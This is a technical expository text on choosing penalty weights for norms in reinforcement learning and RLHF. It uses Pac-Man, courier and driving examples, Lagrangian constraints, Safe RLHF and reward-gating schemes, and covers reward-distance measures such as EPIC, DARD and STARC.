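Agents without norms scored 1,490 on average with DQN and 1,498 with PPO. The Vegan DQN agents averaged 869, about 620 points less, because they lost the points for eating ghosts. Without those points, the DQN agents without norms would have averaged only about 748. The Vegan agents also won 93% of their games, compared with 84% for the agents without norms. In HungryVegan, Pac-Man has to eat one ghost to satisfy the higher norm, so 1.03 ghosts is close to the minimum.

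This is strong evidence that a large enough penalty can almost eliminate violations of a simple norm. With conflicting norms, the result also depends on the learning algorithm. When Neufeld and colleagues used DQN for HungryVegan with the same penalties, Pac-Man missed its meal in 41% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, so in effect the lower-ranked norm usually took precedence. The search can also miss the best penalties. For HungryVegetarian, another set of penalties led to fewer violations of both norms in the final test, 0.08 and 0.05 per game. When agents learned from images, training failed for every norm set that contained conflicts.

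The search avoids the memory problem but still requires a lot of computation. Training an agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so 100 trials of five agents take about 2,500 hours of processor time.

### What *b* decides

The search finds the penalties, but the designer's choice of *b* determines which results count as good. In each game, Pac-Man can miss its meal at most once and eat the forbidden orange ghost at most twice. In the rating formula for HungryVegetarian, one missed meal therefore counts as much as 2*b* orange ghosts, or 20 when *b* is 10 and 200 when it is 100. A larger *b* brings the rating closer to strict lexicographic priority.

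Neufeld and colleagues recalculated which of their trials would have won with other values of *b*. With a higher *b*, the winning trials mostly did only slightly better on the higher norm and violated the lower norm considerably more often. Their scores were also higher, because Pac-Man ate more forbidden ghosts. With a lower *b*, Pac-Man missed slightly more meals but spared many more orange ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues consider this result better overall, and it is their main experimental argument against a strict ranking.

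### The car that never leaves the garage

Their other argument is a thought experiment about a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, and staying in the garage carries none. Under a strict ranking, even the smallest risk outweighs any benefit of the trip, so the car never leaves the garage.

The threshold formula gives the same answer. If a trip is worth 10 and the chance of a collision is one in a million, the penalty needed to make staying at home the best policy is

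10 / 0.000001 = 10 million.

The algorithm would find that penalty and the car would stay parked. This is the correct solution to the problem as stated, but the problem should not ask for the fewest possible collisions regardless of how much task reward is lost.

Neufeld and colleagues reply that a ranking needs some margin for error, so they use a fairly small *b*. A finite penalty can still rule out deliberate violations. In the rating for Vegan, the penalty for eating one ghost equals about 4,490 points of score, more than an agent can score in any game. But a 1% risk of eating one adds an expected penalty of only about 45 points, which better play can make up for. A car with a collision penalty of 1 million would never cause a collision on purpose to save time, but it would accept a one-in-a-million risk of one for a trip worth 10.

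This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that the norm has no price. With a penalty of 1 million, the car makes the trip if the risk is below one in 100,000. With a penalty of 100,000, it accepts ten times that risk. Someone has to decide which is right, and "collisions are never acceptable" doesn't answer the question. (A fixed limit on the probability of a collision would avoid the penalty, but someone would have to choose the limit.)

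### A new environment

Designers who compute the smallest sufficient weight want to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible, but that weight covers only the temptations in the environment they computed it for. An exchange rate of 4.1 protects the garden only until the first rush order. With a weight of 0.71 in the garbage game, using the bin beats the alternative by only 0.024, so moving the bin slightly further away could change the agent's choice. The merchant's computed penalty for entering a dangerous area was 57.5 in one test but only 2.9 in another, which had different norms and a rule that kept the merchant moving towards the market.

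The designer could recompute the weight for every new environment, but that requires knowing the environment in advance. It is safer to set the penalty above the largest task return the agent could gain. For Pac-Man, if we ignore very long games, scores run from about −500 to 1,795, so a penalty of 2,300 would outweigh the gain from any certain and immediate violation. It would still be too small to deter some actions that carry only a small risk of a violation, but a larger penalty can do harm elsewhere. In the HungryVegan search, setting the penalty for eating ghosts too high could make Pac-Man miss its meal more often.

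### When the violation detector makes mistakes

People wrote all the norms in these experiments by hand, and the programs could detect violations with certainty. A delivery robot, however, would have to recognise a private garden from camera images or from what it has learned from people's behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a noisy detector would penalise some lawful actions and miss some violations, which can slow learning and make the resulting policy worse.

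If the detector is perfect and a lawful route exists, raising the penalty above the threshold doesn't change the best policy. But false alarms put an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose the courier's detector misses 10% of trespasses and reports a trespass on 1% of deliveries by the long route. With a penalty of *P*, the shortcut is worth 14 − 0.9*P* on average and the long route is worth 10 − 0.01*P*. The courier prefers the long route if *P* is above about 4.5. But if *P* is above 1,000, the long route's average value is negative too, and the courier does best by staying at the depot.

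| Missed trespasses | False alarms on the long route | Penalties that work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | above 4 |
| 10% | 1% | 4.5 to 1,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 5.7 to 50 |

Strict priority also magnifies slight differences in a learned penalty between lawful actions. Suppose one lawful street is worth 4 more to the courier than another, but the learned function scores it 0.001 lower. Unless the designer rounds small penalties to zero, the courier must take the slower street, and the algorithm would set a weight of over 4,000 to ensure this.

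Raising the penalty can make up for trespasses that the detector misses at random, because the courier can't predict which ones will go unnoticed. It doesn't help if the detector always misses trespasses in the same kind of garden, such as those without a fence. The courier is never penalized for crossing those gardens, however large the penalty is, so a courier that would otherwise cut through a fenced garden has a reason to look for an unfenced one.

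## Replacing the penalty with a limit or a condition

A penalty sets how much reward the agent loses for each violation, and the agent learns how many violations are worth that loss. The courier's makers could instead limit the number of trespasses and let the training algorithm find the penalty that keeps the courier within the limit. They could also make the task reward conditional, so that the courier receives less reward for its deliveries when it has just broken a norm. With either method, nobody has to state directly how much task reward a trespass is worth.

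### One trespass in ten trips

Suppose the makers want the courier to earn as much as it can while averaging at most 0.1 trespasses per trip. This is a constrained problem:

maximise average task return, subject to average cost ≤ limit.

The cost is the norm penalty with its sign reversed, so a trespass has a cost of 1. A courier that takes the shortcut on a share *p* of its trips has an average reward of 10 + 4*p* and an average cost of *p*. Its best policy is to take the shortcut on 10% of trips, for an average reward of 10.4.

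Training algorithms usually solve such problems with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the cost that changes during training:

1. The agent trains for a while on task reward − λ × cost.
2. The algorithm measures the average cost of the agent's recent runs.
3. It adds η × (average cost − limit) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to 0 if the result is negative.
4. It repeats these steps with the new λ.

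If the courier starts with λ = 0 and η = 1 and finds the best route in every round, it takes the shortcut at first, so its average cost is 1 and λ rises by 0.9 per round. After five rounds λ is 4.5, which makes the long route better, and λ then falls by 0.1 per round. When λ drops below 4, the courier takes the shortcut for one round and λ rises by 0.9 again. From then on the courier trespasses in one round out of ten, while λ moves up and down around 4.

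At λ = 4 the two routes are worth the same. The multiplier is also the gain in average reward per unit increase in the limit, so raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would add 0.04. The algorithm calculated λ from the options open to the courier, without using anyone's opinion of trespassing.

The swings are a practical problem because the makers have to stop training at some point, and they may stop in a round when the courier is trespassing. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, change λ more slowly than the policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) damps the swings with a method from control engineering, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a version in which the final policy converges, not just the average over rounds.

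### Why a limit may be easier to set

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, observes that operators already state their requirements as rates, such as helping with at most a few percent of harmful requests. The penalty weight that produces a desired rate is hard to guess. In a test with an ant-like robot, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that a fixed penalty of 1 led to massive violations, while a penalty of 5 kept the agents from learning to earn any reward.

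Weights also don't transfer from one agent to another. Tessler and colleagues set a 25% limit on the average motor torque of six simulated robots, to reduce wear on the motors. A fixed weight of 0.1 left a swimming robot over the limit, at 32.8%, but held a cheetah-like robot to 13.9%, where it earned almost no reward. With an adjustable multiplier, the two robots ended at 24% and 26.7%, and both earned far more reward. But three of the six robots finished slightly over the limit with the multiplier, and one of those three had met the limit and earned more with the fixed weight.

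Another advantage is that the scale of the task reward no longer matters. If the courier earned 100 and 140 instead of 10 and 14, the multiplier would settle at 40 and the courier would still trespass on one trip in ten.

### The scale moves into the limit

The limit is still expressed in units of cost. Suppose the makers had learned a cost of 5 per trespass instead of 1.

| Cost of one trespass | Limit | Trips through the garden | Average task reward | Multiplier |
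| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2% | 10.08 | 0.8 |

If the makers rescale the limit along with the cost, only the multiplier changes. If they leave the limit at 0.1, the courier trespasses a fifth as often. The multiplier times the cost of a trespass is 4 in every row, so the arbitrary scale now affects the number of trespasses rather than the penalty for each one. The strollers' behaviour fits either cost, so a limit of 0.1 on the learned cost could mean one trespass in ten trips or one in fifty.

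One solution is to count violations. With yes-or-no costs like those of Girgis and colleagues, the limit is a violation rate, which is easy to understand. A learned norm, however, then needs a threshold for what counts as a violation. Counting also treats stepping on the lawn and dashing through a playground as equally bad, unless each has its own limit.

The other solution is to set the limit to zero, since multiplying every cost by 5 doesn't change whether the average is zero or below. But if costs are never negative, a limit of zero forbids every violation. This amounts to lexicographic priority, under which the self-driving car never leaves its garage.

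### A quota with a floating price

A limit above zero permits some violations, and the agent may use all of them. In Girgis and colleagues' grid world, violation rates rose towards the 1% limit as the multipliers adjusted. They count this as a strength because the agent uses all the violations it is allowed, but a person the norm protects, such as the owner of the garden, may disagree.

The courier will use its quota on the trips where trespassing gains the most. Suppose some deliveries are rush orders, where the shortcut gains 10 instead of 4, and the limit is again 0.1 trespasses per trip.

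| Share of rush orders | Where the courier trespasses | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | on every rush order and about 5% of ordinary deliveries | 4 |
| 10% | on every rush order | anywhere from 4 to 10 |
| 20% | on half of the rush orders | 10 |

The effective penalty for a trespass depends on how many profitable shortcuts there are. If the resident's exchange rate is 8, she would object to the ordinary trespasses in the first row, but she would have allowed trespasses for the rush orders that the courier took the long way round in the last row. A limit suits a harm that people want to cap in total, such as wear on a lawn. It suits a norm less well when the reason for each violation affects whether it is acceptable.

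### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied limits to language models trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions raised agreement between crowdworkers from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

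A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. A separate cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and also from the labels. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is 0, which gives

probability of an unsafe label = 1 / (1 + exp(−cost)).

The labels thus fix the zero point at the border between safe and unsafe answers, and a clearly safe answer has a negative cost.

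Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. With a limit of 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9.

Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first and −3 in the others. Rescaling the cost model's outputs would change which answers meet a limit of −3, but not which meet a limit of 0. A cost of −3 corresponds to a 5% chance of an unsafe label. If the outputs were all twice as large, answers with an 18% chance would meet the same limit. In the rounds with the limit of −3, they added a term to the cost model's training that pulls its outputs towards zero, which makes −3 harder to reach. The strictness of the limit therefore depends partly on a training setting.

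The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts, and the final model to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The limit can't account for all of the improvement, because each round added new human data, and from the second round this included attacks that researchers had designed to make the model misbehave. Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements of the answers, the extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier.

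### Successors

An average cost measured on a sample can fall below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore trains under a pessimistic limit, then tests statistically whether the model meets the real one. The method produced safe models with high probability in experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The test guards against sampling error but doesn't check whether the limit was well chosen.

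Another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That should make it harder for very safe answers to offset harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, keeps the multiplier on the grounds that a fixed penalty can favour a high-reward run that exceeds the cost budget.

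Girgis and colleagues' driving experiment shows that a limit can be far from a guarantee. They set a limit of 1% on each of three violations, and the table gives the share of real test scenes in which each one occurred.

| Violation | Before reinforcement learning | Equal fixed weights | Limit of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision at fault | 4.7% | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| Leaving the drivable area | 21.1% | 33.9% | 7.2% |
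| Wrong direction | 2.2% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

Training with limits did much better than training with equal weights, but only the rate for driving in the wrong direction came close to 1%.

They also compared their method with GDPO on school-level maths. They set limits on wrong answers and formatting errors and rewarded brevity. The largest model (7 billion parameters) got 88.7% of the answers right, compared with 76.8% under GDPO. GDPO's solutions were half as long, at 127 tokens against 257, which suggests that its model gave up accuracy for brevity.

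### When the scorer is biased

The most direct evidence about the scale of a limit comes from Han, who trained a small model to answer requests that combine text and images. A second model estimated the probability that each answer helped with a harmful request and the probability that it refused a harmless one. Han set a limit of 10% on each probability.

To rank answers, the scorer only has to put them in the right order. A limit also needs the average score to equal the true rate. If the scorer's average is too high by a bias *b* and the multiplier settles, then

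true rate = limit − *b*.

Han's scorer overstated refusals by 0.16, so meeting a limit of 0.10 would have required an impossible refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals kept rising although the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and this pressure not to refuse worked against the limit on harm. Harmful answers fell only to 7.6%, from 8.9% without limits. Han then used a few hundred labelled answers to convert the scores into accurate rates, and harmful answers fell to 4.8%.

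In another test, Han distorted the scores that the limits used but kept the scores in the same order. Raising each score to the power 0.3 turns 0.1 into 0.5, and cubing it turns 0.1 into 0.001. This test used a different scorer, and the harm figures are averages over three training runs.

| Scores used for the limits | Multiplier on harm | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | – | 11.0% |
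| Cubed | fell to zero | 12.2% |
| Unchanged | settled | 7.5% |
| Raised to the power 0.3 | rose to its maximum of 10 | 7.1% |
| Converted to accurate rates | settled | 5.8% |

With cubed scores, the limit stopped having any effect, and with inflated scores, the outcome was determined by the maximum Han had set for the multiplier. So the same 10% limit can have quite different effects under three scorers that rank every answer identically.

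The courier could have the same problem. If its detector reports a trespass on 20% of deliveries by the long route and 90% of those by the shortcut, a courier that always takes the long route still exceeds a limit of 0.1 reported trespasses per trip. The multiplier rises to 50, and the courier leaves half its parcels at the depot even though it never enters a garden.

Han's correction relied on labels from another language model. One person checked 200 answers and mostly agreed with the model that judged the results. A 10% limit on harm therefore means 10% as measured by that model. For a learned norm, the makers would need people to label a sample of the agent's own behaviour, and the strollers' walks can't provide those labels.

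GRPO can also cancel the multiplier, λ. On harmful requests, Han's basic reward was 1 minus the harm score, and the penalty was λ times the same score, so the total was 1 − (1 + λ) × score. GRPO divides this total by its standard deviation within the group, which removes the factor 1 + λ. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model safer. Han avoided this by normalising the basic reward and the penalty separately before applying λ, or by skipping the division.

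The final multiplier from a constrained training run may not work as a fixed weight in later runs. In one of Han's runs, the multiplier peaked at 2.0 and settled at 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 gave a harm rate of 8.1%, close to the 7.6% under the limit, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, no better than having no limit. The early pressure probably caused most of the reduction in harm in a run of only 80 steps.

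### Switching and gating rewards

Some developers use the norm to choose which reward the agent receives, rather than to subtract a penalty, much as Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used one model to score safety and another to score helpfulness. An answer received its safety score as its reward if the prompt was tagged as covering a risky topic or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score.

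On tagged prompts, no amount of helpfulness made up for a lower safety score. On all others, the safety threshold of 0.15 took the place of an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 got a reward of 0.9 if its safety score was 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score was 0.14. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. A higher threshold would catch more of them, but it would also withhold the helpfulness reward from more harmless answers.

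The switch also ranks answers by two scores that measure different things, so a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10 ranks below an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14. Meta standardised the scores only after combining them, which doesn't change that order.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a smoother gate that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is a helpfulness score times a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0. For a borderline violation, the safety score determines how much extra helpfulness makes up for being less safe. For example, a slightly unsafe answer that scores 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.8, while a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.7 gets only 0.7. Halving every safety score would not change which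 answer gets the higher reward, but squaring them would, because the slightly unsafe answer's reward would fall to 0.64.

In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, Yuan and colleagues found that their model gave safer answers to requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and was about as safe on openly malicious ones. The two models also learned from different example answers, so the multiplication may not explain the whole improvement.

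### Changing the policy with a normative prior

A classifier trained to recognise good conduct can also adjust the agent's choices directly. Two of Al Nahian and colleagues' agents multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score, but a third left the reward unchanged. Its network gives each available action a number. Before converting these numbers into probabilities, the agent subtracts the classifier's confidence that an action isn't good conduct from its confidence that it is, and multiplies the action's number by the result. Al Nahian and colleagues call the classifier a normative prior because it learned from stories before the agent was trained on the task.

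Suppose a post-office clerk's network gives 2 to stamping a form and 1 to helping a customer, so on its own it would stamp the form 73% of the time. If the classifier gives 0.5 to stamping and 1.5 to helping, multiplying the two sets of values gives 1 and 1.5, and the clerk stamps the form 38% of the time. If the classifier's outputs were four times as large, the clerk would stamp it 12% of the time. The scale of the classifier's output therefore sets the exchange rate between norms and task reward, and Al Nahian and colleagues mention it as a way to adjust how often the agent follows norms. Taken literally, the multiplication rule also depends on where zero is on the network's scale. Subtracting 3 from both of the network's values wouldn't affect an ordinary agent, but with the original classifier values, this clerk would stamp the form 92% of the time.

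In the post-office game, where helping a customer reduces the agent's task reward, this agent helped far more often than the two that multiplied the reward, but it earned about 40% of the highest task score. Whether the extra help justifies the lower score depends on how much the customers needed it, which the game doesn't measure.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) applies a similar method to agents already trained on game reward alone. Separate classifiers for power, disutility and ethical violations, with an average accuracy of 89%, adjust the agents' action probabilities. Designers can add a norm this way without retraining the agent, but they still have to choose how much weight to give the classifiers.

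### Paying according to reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) treats hand-written and learned norms differently. The hand-written norms cover law and safety, and the system replaces any action that would break them with the closest permitted one. The agent can break the learned social norms, but this lowers its reputation *w*, a number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies positive task rewards by *w* and negative ones by 2 − *w*, so when *w* is 0, the agent receives no positive reward and its negative rewards double.

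After a violation, the reputation recovers by α(e^*w* − 1) + 0.001 at each compliant step. α acts as an exchange rate because it determines how long the agent keeps losing reward. Varys and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid where the agent earns 100 at its goal and loses 1 on every other step. The social norm is to stay off the lawn. The table gives the discounted returns of three paths.

| α | Steps to full recovery | Worst path across the lawn | Milder path across the lawn | Path around the lawn |
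| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The agent keeps off the lawn only when α is about 1.2 or less. Reducing α further doesn't change the best path, and neither does raising a penalty that is already large enough.

In a simulated road junction, the learned norm was how drivers accelerate and brake. Varys and colleagues set a second parameter, τ, to 1 km/h, which is how far the agent could stray from the norm before its reputation fell to zero. With α at 10 or 0.5, the agent crossed in about 200 time steps, faster than the drivers it had learned from, who took 217 to 225. With α at 0.1 it took 225, and its driving was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Choosing α to match the drivers makes sense if the agent should be in as much of a hurry as they were. The drivers were also simulated,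 so the experiment doesn't show how well this method would work with people.

Multiplying every task reward by ten wouldn't change the agent's choices, because a violation removes a share of its reward rather than a fixed amount. But the size of that share depends on timing. If the courier is rewarded only at the door and its reputation recovers in four steps, it loses nothing by crossing a garden ten steps from the door. On the walk home after the last delivery, there is no reward left to reduce, so it can cross every garden without loss at any value of α.

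## What measures of distance between rewards can detect

Whichever method the courier's makers use, the norm may count for too much or too little relative to the task. They could check by training a robot on the total reward and watching what it does, but this is slow and puts real gardens at risk, and good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is right. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but when A is out of reach it goes to C instead of B. Bad behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either, because the training may have failed instead.

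Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions without training an agent. Their method and its successors calculate a reward distance, which is zero when two reward functions differ only in ways that don't matter. This distance can reveal a badly scaled penalty only if developers apply it to the total reward and have a correct total for comparison.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their measure Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes potential shaping, which changes the numbers in a reward function but not the best policy. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward with

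R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward from s′) − (average reward from s) − γ × (overall average reward),

where the averages are over randomly drawn actions and next states, and the overall average is over starting states as well.

Suppose a reward consists only of shaping, with a potential of 0 at the depot and 10 at the door, γ = 0.9, and both states equally likely. Moving from the depot to the door earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moves that start at the door earn −5.5 on average, moves that start at the depot earn 4.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The adjusted reward for moving from the depot to the door is 9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, so the adjustment removes the shaping.

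EPIC then takes a sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted values of the two reward functions. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 if the two sets of values rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so this step removes the scale.

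Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by finding the best policy for the wrong reward. Measured by the true reward, the loss is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ).

K is a number large enough that no move is more than K times as common under either of the two best policies as in the sample. The limit applies even in a new environment, provided the sample covers the moves the agent makes there.

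The limit is very loose, though. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2 / (1 − γ) anyway, so the limit adds no information once K times the distance exceeds 1/8. With uniform sampling, 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 40,000, and the limit is then useful only if the distance is below about 0.000003. In practice, the theorem mainly guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero along with the distance.

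### A test in a maze

The experiments are more encouraging. In PointMaze, a simulated agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions from synthetic data and measured each one's distance from the true reward on randomly chosen moves. They then trained agents on the learned rewards, both in the original maze and in a second one with the wall in a different place.

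| Reward function | Distance from true reward | Return in first maze | Return in second maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

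The two adversarial rewards come from the kind of algorithm MORAL uses in its first stage. The agents that learned alongside them did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards did badly. The rewards were apparently reasonable only for the moves the original agents made. Combining such a reward with a task reward gives the new agent a reason to make other moves.

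Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage so that the measure would miss its error. Mirage matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The distance was only 0.02 on random moves, because they rarely reach that spot, and 0.00005 on an expert's moves. It rose to 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert moves. A learned norm penalty that is missing for one playground would be a similar error, and its makers would find it only if their sample included that playground.

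### DARD and impossible moves

EPIC's averages include moves that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, an example from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022). A hand-written reward function has a definite value for this move, but a learned one wasn't trained on any similar move, so its output could be anything. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's two steps but draws the next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the moves in the averages are possible or close to it.

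In one test, an agent had to cross a scene full of bouncing balls. Agents trained on a reward learned from labels did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward's DARD distance from the true reward was 0.03, but its EPIC distance was 0.69, about what one would expect from an unrelated reward. In another test, with a robot arm, agents trained on a reward learned from labels scored 82, and agents trained on one learned from comparisons scored 33. EPIC put the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward (0.17 against 0.18). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.06 for comparisons and 0.05 for labels hardly suggest such a difference in performance.

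Wulfe and colleagues give no limit on lost return for DARD. DARD also assumes the environment will work the same way after deployment. Noise can dominate its result where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward.

EPIC is also less reliable when moves are missing from the sample. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) simulated an eight-state environment in which removing the shaping should give the same value every time. The standard deviation of EPIC's values was 0 with all moves in the sample, 2.84 with a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The paper proposes a measure with additional averages that cancel more of the shaping when data are scarce.

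### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, turned EPIC's approach into a general recipe for Standardised Reward Comparison:

1. Standardise each reward function by removing shaping and redistribution (moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average).
2. Normalise it by dividing by some measure of its size.
3. Compare the results with an ordinary distance.

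One way to standardise a reward R is to choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculate V(s), its expected return from each state. The new reward for an action is the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. Averaging removes the effect of redistributing reward among next states.

The guarantee covers any change of policy that the learned reward favours, not just a change to the best one. Let the range be the gap between the best and worst policies' returns under the true reward. The loss under the true reward is then never more than

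U × range × distance,

and for some change of policy it is at least

L × range × distance,

where U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two reward functions. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

Geometry explains why the limit works both ways. We can describe each policy by how often it makes each move, counting later moves for less. Its return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so a reward function acts like a vector, and a policy's return depends on how far the policy lies along it. Standardising removes the parts of the vector along which no two policies differ, and normalising removes its length, so only the angle between the two reward vectors remains. If the angle is zero, both reward functions rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, some change of policy raises the return under one reward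 function and lowers it under the other, and a wider angle allows a bigger loss.

EPIC has no such lower limit, partly because it doesn't remove the effects of redistribution. By day, the STARC distance between the penalty for every trespass and the doubled penalty for trespasses the owner sees is zero, but the EPIC distance isn't. The two penalties stop being equivalent at night, so EPIC's larger distance would have been a useful warning. STARC is the better choice if the makers know where the robot will work, but EPIC has an advantage if they don't.

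Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in small environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They checked how closely each measure's distances correlated with the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. The results depended heavily on how size and distance were calculated. Using sums of absolute values for both raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one such change to EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052.

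STARC is harder to calculate in large environments. In the robot-arm environment, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate distances from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 2. They got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, when the distance should have been 0. They got 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, but nobody could tell from a distance of 0.90 that two rewards are equivalent. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating V can take as much computation as training an agent, which these measures were supposed to avoid.

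### Why a penalty alone isn't enough

All these measures are designed to ignore scale. Suppose the courier chooses once between staying at the depot, taking the shortcut and taking the long route.

| | Depot | Shortcut | Long route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Small penalty | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Large penalty | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Task reward + small penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Task reward + large penalty | 0 | −8 | 1 |

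With only one state, removing the shaping just subtracts each row's average. The two penalties are then perfectly correlated, so their EPIC, DARD and STARC distances are all 0. A learned penalty can therefore be at distance 0 from the true norm and still be ten times too small.

The two totals, however, are far apart. After subtracting the averages, they are (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) and (2.33, −5.67, 3.33). Their correlation is −0.41, so their distance is √(1.41 / 2) = 0.84, which is more than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards. With the small penalty, the courier is indifferent between the shortcut and the long route, and with the large one it always takes the long route.

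The same problem affects studies of how well people's values can be learned. Skalse and Abate analyse how wrong a learned reward can be when the model of human behaviour is inaccurate. Because they measure this with STARC, a wrong noise level doesn't count as an error.

### Reading a distance between totals

A smaller distance between totals doesn't always mean better decisions. If the correct penalty is 1.1, the long route is slightly better than the shortcut.

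| Penalty used | Distance from correct total | Courier takes | Loss by the correct total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | shortcut | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.81 | long route | 0 |

The penalty of 0.9 is much closer to the truth than the penalty of 10, but only it makes the courier trespass. The penalty of 10 is far from the truth because it gets another comparison wrong. If roadworks closed the long route, the correct reward would send the courier through the garden, for a total of 0.9, while a penalty of 10 would keep the courier at the depot. The distance is useful as a warning about changed circumstances, but makers who treat it as an error rate for today's deliveries would choose the wrong penalty.

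The distance understates differences between very large penalties. The totals with penalties of 10 and 1,000 are only 0.05 apart, because the norm dominates both. STARC's guarantee has a related weakness, since it limits the loss as a share of the range. If the correct penalty is 1,000, the range is 999, and a loss of 1% of the range is about 10, five times the most the courier can earn from its task.

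The makers also need a correct total as the reference. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) recommend distance measures when data with the true reward are available. But a correct total already contains the correct exchange rate, so if the total is simple enough to read, the makers can copy the rate from it without calculating a distance. The measures are more useful when at least one of the rewards is a neural network that nobody can read.

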